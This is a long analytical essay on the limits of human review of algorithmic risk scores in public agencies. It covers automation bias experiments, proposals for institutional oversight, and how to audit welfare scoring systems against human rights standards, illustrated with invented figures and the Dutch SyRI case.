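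The workers did not simply follow the score. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of the children with high scores, but they chose better. Child protection staff recorded injuries for about 11% of the investigated children in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the control group. Among children with the top score of 20 whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when the teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. There were few such children, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

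The trial also bears on discrimination. In the control group, teams were far more likely to investigate Black children with low risk scores than other children with low scores. When teams could see the scores, they investigated both groups at similar rates. But the sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

To find out whether the workers improved on the score, Grimon and Mills needed to know what would have happened if the score alone had decided which children to investigate. The law ruled out testing this on real families, so they estimated the result of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They generously assumed, in the score's favour, that children outside that 30% whom workers had investigated would have been no worse off without the investigation.

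Under any realistic assumption about the benefit of an investigation, workers with the score still did slightly better than this best case, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that the score helped the workers, but weaker evidence that they improved on it.

More direct evidence on whether staff catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a similar tool to show wrong scores for some families. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that call staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Green mentions this result as an exception to the general pattern.

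### Experiments outside live public decisions

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants judged teachers' performance. Each participant saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about a teacher. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

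The researchers did find what they call selective adherence among 904 members of the public. These participants were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the absence of this bias among civil servants may not last, or extend to countries that had no such scandal.

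The European Commission's research centre tested whether reviewers would correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. A third had no AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

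Participants followed both kinds of AI equally often. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

The discriminatory advice still had an effect. Participants working alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared among those using the fair AI, and those using the generic AI favoured men. A system can therefore change the overall pattern of decisions even if reviewers often reject its advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research centre, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

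A hiring experiment at the University of Washington supports the same conclusion. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the participants' choices reflected the racial bias that researchers had built into the simulated AI advice.

A smaller experiment on parole is more favourable to reviewers, but its main result is doubtful. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to people based on real criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice plus a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was. The advice was simulated and designed to be right exactly half the time.

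Accuracy stayed close to 60% in all three conditions, but the average gap between participants' accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when they decided alone to 17 with advice and 11 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but chance could explain most or all of the improvement. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and saw no significant problem with these unequal numbers, but gaps due to chance shrink as the number of decisions grows. An unbiased person who gets 60% of cases right at random would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points.

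The experiment's averages can still be used in the error formula. They imply that participants with plain AI advice corrected about 51% of the wrong recommendations and changed about 32% of the right ones to wrong answers. Reviewers with these rates would reduce errors only if a system were wrong more than 39% of the time. The rates shouldn't be applied to a system that is usually right, because people may well reject less of its advice.

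*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed almost 59,000 real searches for job candidates at Jobindex, a private Danish recruitment company. Recruiters who looked at an AI's recommended candidates before searching a database themselves produced lists with a fairer gender balance than either the AI alone or recruiters who chose to skip its recommendations.

The company hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which made direct discrimination harder. Recruiters also decided when to use the AI, partly based on the type of job, so the jobs may explain some of the difference. A balanced list also doesn't show that the recruiters caught mistakes about who was suitable.

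### Why the results differ

The studies differ in whether anything real depended on the decision, and in what reviewers knew that the system didn't.

| Study | Who decided | Real decisions? | What reviewers knew that the system didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Colorado social workers | Yes, in a public agency | The new allegation |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Pennsylvania call staff | Yes, in a public agency | What the caller had said |
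| Kaya and Bogers | Danish recruiters | Yes, in a private company | The results of their own searches |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Dutch citizens and civil servants | No | Conflicting evidence supplied in the experiment |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Bank and human resources staff online | No, but with small payments | Gender and nationality, if the AI was fair |
| Daish and colleagues | American volunteers online | No | Nothing of use |

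Private information probably explains much of the pattern. The Colorado workers knew what the caller had just alleged and that the score left it out, so they could disagree with the score for a good reason. The parole volunteers had no comparable information, so any disagreement was largely a guess.

A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues supports this explanation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, but the combination tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI.

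Officials' private information improves decisions only if it is relevant and they use it consistently. A judge, for example, sees the defendant in person, and some of what the judge notices may prompt prejudice.

Group discussion may have helped in Colorado too, because a colleague can question a decision that a person working alone would have let through. One worker would read the allegation aloud before another looked up the score, and the whole team had to agree on the decision. But Grimon and Mills did not compare teams with individual decision-makers, and larger teams did not clearly prevent more harm than smaller ones.

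Psychologists distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when an officer stops a payment with the hospital letter on the desk. In errors of omission, people miss a problem because the system gave no alert. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found in a 2010 review that both experts and beginners are susceptible, and that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention.

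A system can also help officials by reducing their workload. Colorado workers previously had to piece together a family's history from several records. With the score, their notes more often mentioned who had custody and what had recently changed at home. Grimon and Mills think the score freed the workers to concentrate on the new allegation. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as when the notes expressed uncertainty.

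Saving effort in this way can also make people careless. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited more from a lower-quality AI than from a better one. He called this carelessness "falling asleep at the wheel". If an agency improves its system, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

Explanations have a disappointing record of helping people catch a model's errors. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Unequal Uncertainty*, as Green does, that an explanation makes people more willing to accept a model's advice whether or not it is right. In the parole experiment, the bias charts did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI, and they made the software harder to use. The Colorado workers had no explanation of individual scores, but they had learned in training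 what the score predicted and when to disregard it, for example when a caller clearly alleged sexual abuse of a child with no previous record. Reviewers may find it more useful to know what information a system omits than to see a chart of what it used.

Finally, officials respond to the consequences of disagreeing with a system. Colorado workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score. Some other agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. These requirements discourage careless disagreement, but they also favour agreement, as Nevada's plan for its referees does.

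Loyalty to an employer can have a similar effect. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A welfare officer whose manager wants savings may do the same.

### What reduces automation bias

Training helps somewhat, but in the research that Green reviews, automation bias persisted even after people received training and explicit instructions to check the system. Training about a system's particular gaps seems more promising than general advice to be careful.

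Henderson and Scrimgeour also advise officials to judge a case before they see the AI's answer, and this advice has better support. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing" reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked it less. The Colorado procedure included a mild version, since teams heard the allegation before they saw the score. The Danish recruiters did well even though they saw the AI's list first, but they then had to search for candidates themselves, which may have kept them from stopping at that list.

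An agency could also direct reviewers' attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. Under "selective abstention", the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the official decides without it. Under "selective friction", the official sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives an outcome the probability *p*, the entropy is:

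*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 0 when the model gives the outcome a probability *p* of 0% or 100%, and its maximum is 1, when *p* is 50%. The agency chooses a level above which the system withholds or marks the prediction.

Models are often less certain about groups that were poorly represented in their training data. If the system withholds uncertain predictions, members of these groups will more often wait for a slower, unaided decision. Sargeant and colleagues therefore think warnings are easier to defend under British equality law, but they leave open whether warnings improve decisions.

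If the invented welfare score gave a typical flagged claimant a 24% probability of having been overpaid, the entropy would be about 0.8. Most flagged files could then carry a warning, and officers would soon stop noticing it. The score can also be wrong when its entropy is low. If it treated every break in payments as a strong sign of overpayment, the file of the woman who had been in hospital would carry no warning.

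### Green's alternative

Green proposes a two-stage process called "institutional oversight", in which an agency would have to justify using a system before it could do so. He doesn't want governments to remove the human reviewers and let systems decide alone.

In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why the system is appropriate. Some uses would be forbidden outright, and Green suggests facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the system is. If the decision requires little discretion and tests show that the system is reliable, the system can do most of the work. If the decision requires a lot of discretion and the system is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, they should use it only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions.

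The agency must then show that its staff can do the review it plans to rely on. Green suggests starting with quick experiments on volunteers, then moving to laboratory tests with the officials who would use the system. If the agency adopts the system, it continues monitoring, for example by checking whether officials' overrides differ by race.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and has to respond to them.

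The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on agencies, because reviewers' performance varies so much between settings that an agency can't assume its own staff will do well. An elected council may still approve a harmful system, especially one aimed at an unpopular minority, so a vote can't replace the limits that human rights law sets. Small authorities would also struggle to pay for several rounds of experiments. They could share results, but only if their staff work under similar conditions.

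The Colorado trial also suggests a change to Green's order of testing. Volunteers in a laboratory would not have had the social workers' experience, their colleagues or the pressure of a real allegation, so a poor result could have led the county to reject a useful tool. For a tool that only adds information, a randomised trial with the agency's own staff is a better test. Such a trial would be the wrong way to test the invented agency's automatic stop on payments, because people wrongly flagged would lose their income during the experiment.

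## How to turn human rights standards into audit tests

Green's proposal would require an agency to show that a system and its reviewers work before adopting the system, but most of the evidence would still come from the agency. In an audit against human rights standards, a person or body independent of everyone responsible for the system instead examines it and how officials use it, and compares both with criteria taken from human rights law.

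Agencies usually write their own impact assessments, which are mostly forecasts. An auditor looks at what happened and can treat the assessment as a list of promises to check. If the hypothetical welfare agency promised that officers would hear from every claimant before stopping a payment, the auditor can count how many claimants they heard from first.

Certification concerns the product. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a supplier will have to show that its system meets the Act's technical requirements, and for most government uses the supplier can do this check itself. The invented score could pass both this check and a technical risk assessment, since neither covers the agency's rule for stopping payments. A fairness test is narrower still, since it compares a system's results for different groups. An auditor needs one, but it doesn't show whether claimants received reasons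 or got their money back.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has published an operational framework for government AI that draws on the human rights treaties and case law of the Americas. It calls for an audit before a state adopts a system and periodic audits while the system is in use. Auditors should end each periodic audit by assessing whether the state should keep the system. The framework is a campaigning organisation's reading of the law and is not legally binding, but it sets out in unusual detail what auditors should examine.

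### From a right to a finding

Human rights treaties guarantee rights such as equality and an effective remedy, but do not specify how to measure compliance. An auditor therefore turns each right into a criterion (what the agency must do), chooses an indicator (something measurable that shows whether the agency does it), collects evidence and states a finding. The table applies these steps to four rights, using invented results.

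| Right | Criterion | Indicator | Evidence | Finding (invented example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | No group gets more false flags than another without an objective and reasonable justification | False flags per 100 correctly paid people in each group | Payment records and a full check of randomly chosen flagged files | 7.8 in one group and 2.9 in the other, with no justification on file |
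| Privacy | The agency uses only data that the law allows and the score needs | Kinds of data that the score could do without | The statute, a list of data sources, and test runs with one source removed | Ten years of address history add nothing to the score |
| Reasons | Claimants can learn which facts made the agency suspicious | Share of letters that give a specific and true reason | 100 randomly chosen letters, read against their files | 64 letters mention only "irregularities" |
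| Remedy | Someone with the power to do so promptly corrects mistakes | Days from a successful complaint to repayment | Complaint files and bank records | Half of successful claimants wait more than 71 days |

Choosing the indicator takes the most judgment. The agency could truthfully report that it sent every claimant a letter, but that figure would be worthless if most letters explained nothing. EFF asks for two kinds of explanation, and a letter about "irregularities" provides neither. The first gives the person the reasoning behind the particular decision in plain language, including what part officials played in it. The second shows that the institution followed good practice when it designed and used the system.

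The UN human rights office's 2012 guide to indicators helps auditors avoid testing only what is easiest to check. It distinguishes structural indicators, such as laws and policies, from process indicators, which cover what officials do, and outcome indicators, which cover what people end up with. The invented agency has a statutory right of appeal and a complaints team, but an auditor who checked only the statute would miss that claimants who win still wait months for their money.

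Sometimes an agency lacks the records an auditor needs. EFF argues that state authorities must show that a decision was not discriminatory or otherwise arbitrary, so the person affected doesn't have to prove that it was. On that view, an auditor should record a failure when the agency cannot show that it meets a criterion. This is hard on small authorities with poor records, but the opposite rule would let an agency pass by collecting no data. The framework would also have agencies start with a small pilot and publish a comparison with the previous process, which gives a later auditor a baseline.

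### Comparing false flags between groups

Suppose the invented agency records ethnicity, and the auditor compares the majority, Group A, with a minority, Group B.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Overpaid | 1,600 (2%) | 400 (2%) |
| Paid correctly | 78,400 | 19,600 |
| False flags | 2,280 | 1,520 |
| False flags as a share of those paid correctly | 2.9% | 7.8% |

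A correctly paid member of Group B is 2.7 times as likely to get a false flag as a correctly paid member of Group A. Group B makes up a fifth of recipients but gets 40% of the false flags. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.5 to 2.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

A real agency has no complete list of who was overpaid. To estimate how many flags were false, the auditor would need experienced staff to fully examine a random sample of flagged files from each group. The exact number of correctly paid people matters less, because overpayments are rare. If 4% of Group B were overpaid instead of 2%, the same 1,520 false flags would give a rate of 7.9% instead of 7.8%.

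An agency's past decisions are a poor standard for testing whether its AI system discriminates. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, built a program to sort applications using its earlier admissions decisions. The program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background, so an auditor who judged it against those decisions would have found it accurate.

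A ratio of 2.7 is enough to require an explanation. Under European law, a rule that looks neutral but puts a group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the authority can justify it. In *D.H. and Others v the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered figures showing that Roma children in Ostrava were far more likely than others to be in special schools for children with learning difficulties. It held that reliable and significant statistics can create a presumption of discrimination, which the state must then rebut.

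The ratio doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the agency may be able to justify the disparity. It can't argue that Group B is overpaid more often, since the rate is 2% in both groups. But it might argue that members of Group B more often have several part-time jobs, and that the score reacts to irregular wages because they cause overpayments. The auditor can test whether the disparity is necessary. Suppose a version of the score that averages wages over three months finds 1,150 overpayments instead of 1,200 and reduces Group B's false flags from 1,520 to 780. It would be very hard to justify keeping the old version, which finds 50 more overpayments, worth €1,500 a week, but wrongly puts 740 more members of Group B under suspicion.

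The answer could be different if no alternative did better and a flag led only to a brief check of records that did not burden the claimant. Human rights law sets no ratio above which a difference becomes unlawful, and equal rates would not prove that the agency had acted lawfully. Using ethnicity as an input to the score could be direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify.

### Testing officers with known errors

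The auditor also has to find out how many of the 3,800 false flags the officers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking human oversight. A checklist covers items such as whether staff have had training and whether the system has a stop button. An experiment measures whether overseers notice wrong outputs and correctly override them. The checklist is cheap but may reveal little about whether oversight works. The experiment provides direct evidence, but it requires expertise, and its results may not apply to another office.

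Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. If a decision can stop someone's income, the auditor should run an experiment even when the checklist shows no problems, because officers can complete their training and still miss most errors.

In the hypothetical agency, the auditor has officers review, under ordinary working conditions, 200 files that the auditor knows were falsely flagged. The officers clear 60 of them, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 36%. At that rate, they would clear 1,140 of the 3,800 real false flags, and the other 2,660 would still stop a payment. Even if the true rate were 36%, about 2,400 people would wrongly lose their income.

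An officer who cleared every flag would get all 200 of those files right, so the auditor also includes 200 files with correct flags. Suppose the officers clear 20 of these, or 10%. At that rate, they would miss 120 of the 1,200 overpayments that the score correctly flagged in the real files. Mistakes on flagged files would fall from 3,800 to 2,780, so the officers do better than the score alone, but a person with a false flag would still have a 70% chance of losing the payment.

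Auditors can model their test files on *Known Good, Known Bad*, a 2026 protocol for checking AI judgment in science. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified reference copy and introduces one known error. A welfare auditor could take a closed case in which a tribunal confirmed the claimant's full entitlement, change the identifying details, and add a gap in payments along with a hospital letter that explains it. If officers confirm the system's flag, the auditor knows they missed the explanation in the letter.

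The protocol also compares neutral instructions with explicit instructions to look for errors. If officers catch many more false flags when the auditor tells them to look, they know how to find them but don't do so in their normal work. That would suggest the cause is workload or habit, and extra training would probably not help much.

Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The welfare auditor should spread the test files over several weeks of ordinary work, so that officers can't recognise them and the mix of files stays close to normal. No real payment should depend on a test file.

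The auditor should also add some test cases at the start, before the system scores them, and check whether they reach an officer at all. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are. If an agency sends officers only the cases in which its system is uncertain, they will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. *Beyond accuracy* did not test how well reviewers perform, and it measured correctness against labels by human coders, who can be wrong. An auditor's "known" errors can also be mislabelled, so the auditor should have two experienced people separately decide the correct answer for each test case.

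Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't explicitly require such an experiment, although The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for testing while the Act was still a proposal. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. An auditor has to look at both, since the supplier may have designed the red warning at the top of each file while the agency gave officers 12 minutes to read the file.

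### Time, overrides and penalties

The experiment shows that officers miss most false flags, but the auditor still has to explain why. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), lists four conditions for effective oversight. Three overlap with the five conditions of capacity. The fourth is that operators' intentions fit their role, because an officer who is able to clear a flag may care more about meeting a savings target.

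Average time per case can mislead. An officer who spends an hour on one file and two minutes on each of the next five averages about 12 minutes, so the auditor should look at how the times vary. A small experiment can show whether officers have too little time. If officers given an hour per test file cleared 140 of the 200 false flags, while those given 12 minutes cleared 60, the agency could no longer blame the officers' competence.

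Auditors also need to read override records with care, because officers can clear many flags and still miss most of the wrong ones. At the rates in the invented test, officers would clear about 1,260 of the 5,000 flags, or 25%, while officers who made no mistakes would clear 76%. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on AI safety, recommends examining the quality of overrides, how often staff refer cases upwards, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. In the invented agency, the auditor would reread a sample of cleared and confirmed files, then use bank records to check that payments continued after officers cleared flags.

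The log may not show pressure from managers. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers were allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The override rate would also have been low if advisers had simply agreed with the algorithm, so an auditor needs confidential interviews and staff appraisals to tell the difference. The auditor should also check whether clearing a flag takes more paperwork than confirming it, and how managers treat the officers who clear the most flags.

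### Who can carry out the audit

Several institutions have some of the powers that this work requires. The table describes the usual position in Europe, though national laws differ.

| Auditor | What it can examine | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Government records, spending and contracts | Report to parliament | Usually can't order an agency to stop |
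| Data protection authority | Personal data, equipment and premises | Order changes or ban the processing | Its powers concern the use of personal data |
| Equality body | Complaints, and information from agencies | Investigate, and often support court cases | Often has few technical staff |
| AI Act market surveillance authority | Technical documents and, in limited cases, source code | Order corrective measures | Most high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
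| Court | Evidence that the parties must disclose | Make binding orders and award compensation | Someone has to bring a case |
| Outside researcher | Published material and replies to information requests | Publish findings | Has no general right of access |

National audit offices already check whether public programmes are lawful and worth their cost, so they can examine the score, the contract and the staffing together. In 2020, the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on auditing machine learning. A data protection authority has stronger enforcement powers and could stop the invented agency from running the score, but EU countries may exempt public bodies from GDPR fines. Two EU directives adopted in 2024 set minimum standards for the independence, resources and powers of equality bodies, and EU countries had to put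 these directives into national law by June 2026.

Article 77 of the AI Act originally let bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents about listed high-risk systems. The amended version (shown beside the original in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*) covers information as well as documents and drops the reference to the list, but it requires the bodies to go through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone has broken the law, a rights body can ask that authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system, which the authority must do within a reasonable time.

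An equality body could use this power to have the authority repeat the comparison between Groups A and B. The power probably doesn't cover the experiment with known errors, because the article provides for tests of the AI system, which doesn't include the officers. The article also covers only records that exist under the Act, and suppliers don't yet have to produce most of the records for high-risk systems. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, Ireland's human rights and equality commission (IHREC) welcomed parts of a draft EU note on applying the article, including the passages on joint investigations, but warned that other parts could unduly narrow the powers of rights bodies.

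The July 2026 amendments also complicate supervision. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) makes the European Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of a supplier whose system runs on a general-purpose model it developed itself, with exceptions for areas such as the courts. The AI Office can order access to the system and appoint independent auditors. If a welfare agency bought a claims assistant from such a supplier, the AI Office would supervise the supplier, but the national authority would normally supervise the agency.

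Courts can shift the burden of proof to an organisation that keeps its methods secret. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that women could not work out why they earned less than men. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if women's average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A welfare agency with an unexplained score and a ratio of 2.7 should expect a similar argument.

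Outside researchers depend on freedom of information requests, leaks or an agency's goodwill, but they can choose questions that an official body would avoid. EFF wants independent experts to be able to audit systems on behalf of the people affected. To be independent, any auditor should choose the sample and be free to publish without the agency's permission, and no part of the fee should depend on the result. Someone who helped design the score shouldn't audit it.

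### Trade secrets and classified systems

EFF proposes giving auditors the source code, a runnable version of the software, and anonymised training and test data. In the invented agency, the code would show how the score treats a gap in payments, but an auditor would also need staffing records and logs to learn about the 12-minute limit. Anonymised data can also be inadequate for the audit if the agency has removed the details that show each person's group.

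Suppliers often answer such requests by claiming a trade secret. EFF relies on the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which has said that only human authors have a human right to benefit from their creations. A company can own intellectual property under other laws, but not as a human right. The Committee added that protecting authors must not prevent states from meeting their core duties in areas such as food, health and education. This is a convincing reason to put claimants' rights above a company's commercial interest, though an auditor still needs a statute, court order or contract to obtain the code.

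Confidential inspection resolves much of the conflict. Bodies that obtain documents under Article 77 must keep protected information confidential, and other auditors can accept similar terms. They can then publish error rates and findings without revealing the code. Publishing the number of innocent people an agency flags would hardly help fraudsters, though the agency may have good reason to hide the exact pattern that triggers a flag.

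The public may not know that a classified system exists. Some countries use specialised reviewers with security clearance. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a legal right to nearly all the relevant information that departments hold, apart from cabinet secrets, and publishes reports with the classified details removed. Such a body could secretly compare false matches between groups and then announce that it had found a disparity. Outsiders couldn't check the calculation, so they would have to rely much more on the reviewer's independence and skill.

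### What a public register gives an auditor

Auditors also need to know which systems exist. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish registers of the algorithms they use. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries.

The entries came from 42 organisations, although Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies. A reader can't tell whether the others use no AI or haven't reported it. The government could settle this by requiring every organisation to file a return, even an empty one. About 86% of the listed systems are for government employees to use, and 24% of entries don't specify their data practices. Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments, although Canada's directive requires them for many systems.

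The register is least informative about the work of officials. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. The register contains almost nothing about how officers review its flags, so an outsider can't tell whether further screening is optional or compulsory after a flag. The register also doesn't name Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used to process visa, study permit and work permit applications. The department may have left it out or listed it under another name.

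Das and colleagues studied the register and did not inspect the systems, so a missing description of staff training doesn't show that staff had none. They argue that registers like this risk making AI visible without helping anyone contest it. That criticism is fair, but an auditor can use even a thin entry to find out which department to question. For example, one entry describes a model that identifies employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. An auditor could ask how often the model is wrong and whether claimants lose money as a result.

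A more useful register would include much of what EFF recommends: the budget, the reasons for adopting the system, all impact assessments, performance figures, the roles of people and AI in the decision, and how to seek a review. For a system like the invented score, it should also give the number of flags, the share that officers cleared, the error rates for each group and the date of the last audit.

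### When measures of fairness conflict

A system often can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Suppose the invented score finds 60% of overpaid people in each group, correctly flagging 960 people in Group A and 240 in Group B. When false flags are included, about 30% of Group A's flags are correct, but only 14% of Group B's. The score treats Group B worse on two measures, and a better score could in principle improve both, because the groups are overpaid at the same rate.

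If the rates of overpayment differ, some of the conflict is unavoidable. Let *p* be the share of a group that is overpaid, *r* the share of overpaid people whom the score finds, and *v* the share of flags that are right. The false-flag rate among correctly paid people is:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *r*

Now suppose 2% of Group A and 4% of Group B are overpaid. The score finds 60% of overpaid people in each group, and 24% of its flags are right in each. By the formula, it falsely flags 3.9% of correctly paid people in Group A and 7.9% in Group B, about twice the rate, even though a flag is equally likely to be right in either group. When *p* differs between groups, the agency can't make *r*, *v* and the false-flag rate all equal unless the score makes no errors.

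One such dispute began in the United States in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had wrongly marked Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company that made COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups, which is a different measure from the one ProPublica used.

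The auditor should choose an error measure based on the right being protected and the effect of an error. For a scheme that stops payments, the false-flag rate matters most because it measures how often people wrongly lose money. If the agency used the score to offer people help with their claims, the rate at which it missed people who needed help would matter more. The agency could equalise false-flag rates by requiring stronger evidence before flagging anyone in Group B, but that would treat individuals differently because of their ethnicity and might be unlawful. It would be better to keep paying everyone until an officer decides, because this reduces the harm of a false flag in both groups.

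### Groups that the data leave out

The comparison between Groups A and B was possible only because the invented agency recorded ethnicity. Many European agencies don't, often for good reasons, since such records are sensitive and governments have misused them. An auditor could ask a random sample of recipients to state their ethnicity voluntarily, or have a national statistics office match the agency's records with its own and return only totals. Guessing ethnicity from names or postcodes is cheaper, but wrong guesses can hide or exaggerate a disparity.

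In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council made some of this work easier by allowing organisations that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, including ethnicity and health, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only exceptionally, when it is strictly necessary and other data is inadequate, and they must delete the data afterwards. The rule doesn't oblige them to look for bias. It also forbids access by other parties, which could include an outside auditor without separate legal powers. The agency might then have to run the comparison itself, using a calculation the auditor specified.

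Small groups are hard to audit even with complete records. If the score falsely flagged 12 of 200 correctly paid people in a small minority, the rate would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 10%. The rate for recipients overall, 3.9%, falls within that interval, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the group fares worse, and it would be wrong to report that the group is safe. Combining several years of data or interviewing the people affected would give the auditor more evidence.

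A system can treat people unfairly even if they belong to no group that the law protects. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that AI can sort people into new classes unrelated to characteristics such as skin colour, and that most discrimination statutes don't cover these classes. For example, a score might repeatedly and wrongly flag people whose two employers pay them on different days. An auditor who compared only ethnic groups would miss this, so the audit should also check what else the wrongly flagged people have in common.

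### Why proportionality still needs judgment

An auditor can often show that a milder measure would have worked, as with the version of the score that averaged wages. The judgment is harder when every option has a serious drawback. Suppose the milder version still spared 740 members of Group B a false flag but found only 700 overpayments instead of 1,200. The agency would lose €15,000 a week in overpayments that the original score would have found. The auditor has no formula for deciding whether greater equality justifies that loss.

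EFF warns against the "formalism trap", the mistake of assuming that mathematics can fully capture a social idea such as fairness. An agency that only set a maximum ratio of 2 could meet its target and still stop the rent money of people who had done nothing wrong. People can also disagree about the procedure, the context and whether those affected had a real chance to object. The auditor should publish the figures, explain what a false flag does to a claimant and record which alternatives the agency considered. If the auditor concludes that the burden is disproportionate, the report should give the reasons so that a court can test them.

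## What courts and auditors found in government systems

In February 2020 a Dutch court had to decide whether a fraud detection system was proportionate, even though the government refused to disclose how the system worked. Other courts, ombudsmen and auditors have since examined systems that failed for different reasons, and better human review would have made little difference in several of those cases.

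### A secret risk model

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, let Dutch authorities look for benefit, tax and labour fraud by combining their records. A group of authorities, such as a city council and the tax office, asked the social affairs minister to run a project. All projects so far have been in "problem" neighbourhoods. The law allowed 17 broad categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. Software linked the files under pseudonyms and gave each person points for suspicious facts, such as renting several lock-up garages while registering several vehicles within a short time. Rarer facts earned more points. If the total passed a cut-off, analysts at the labour inspectorate looked at the person's decrypted data and removed hits they thought were false. The remaining people became the subjects of risk reports, which the ministry could keep for two years.

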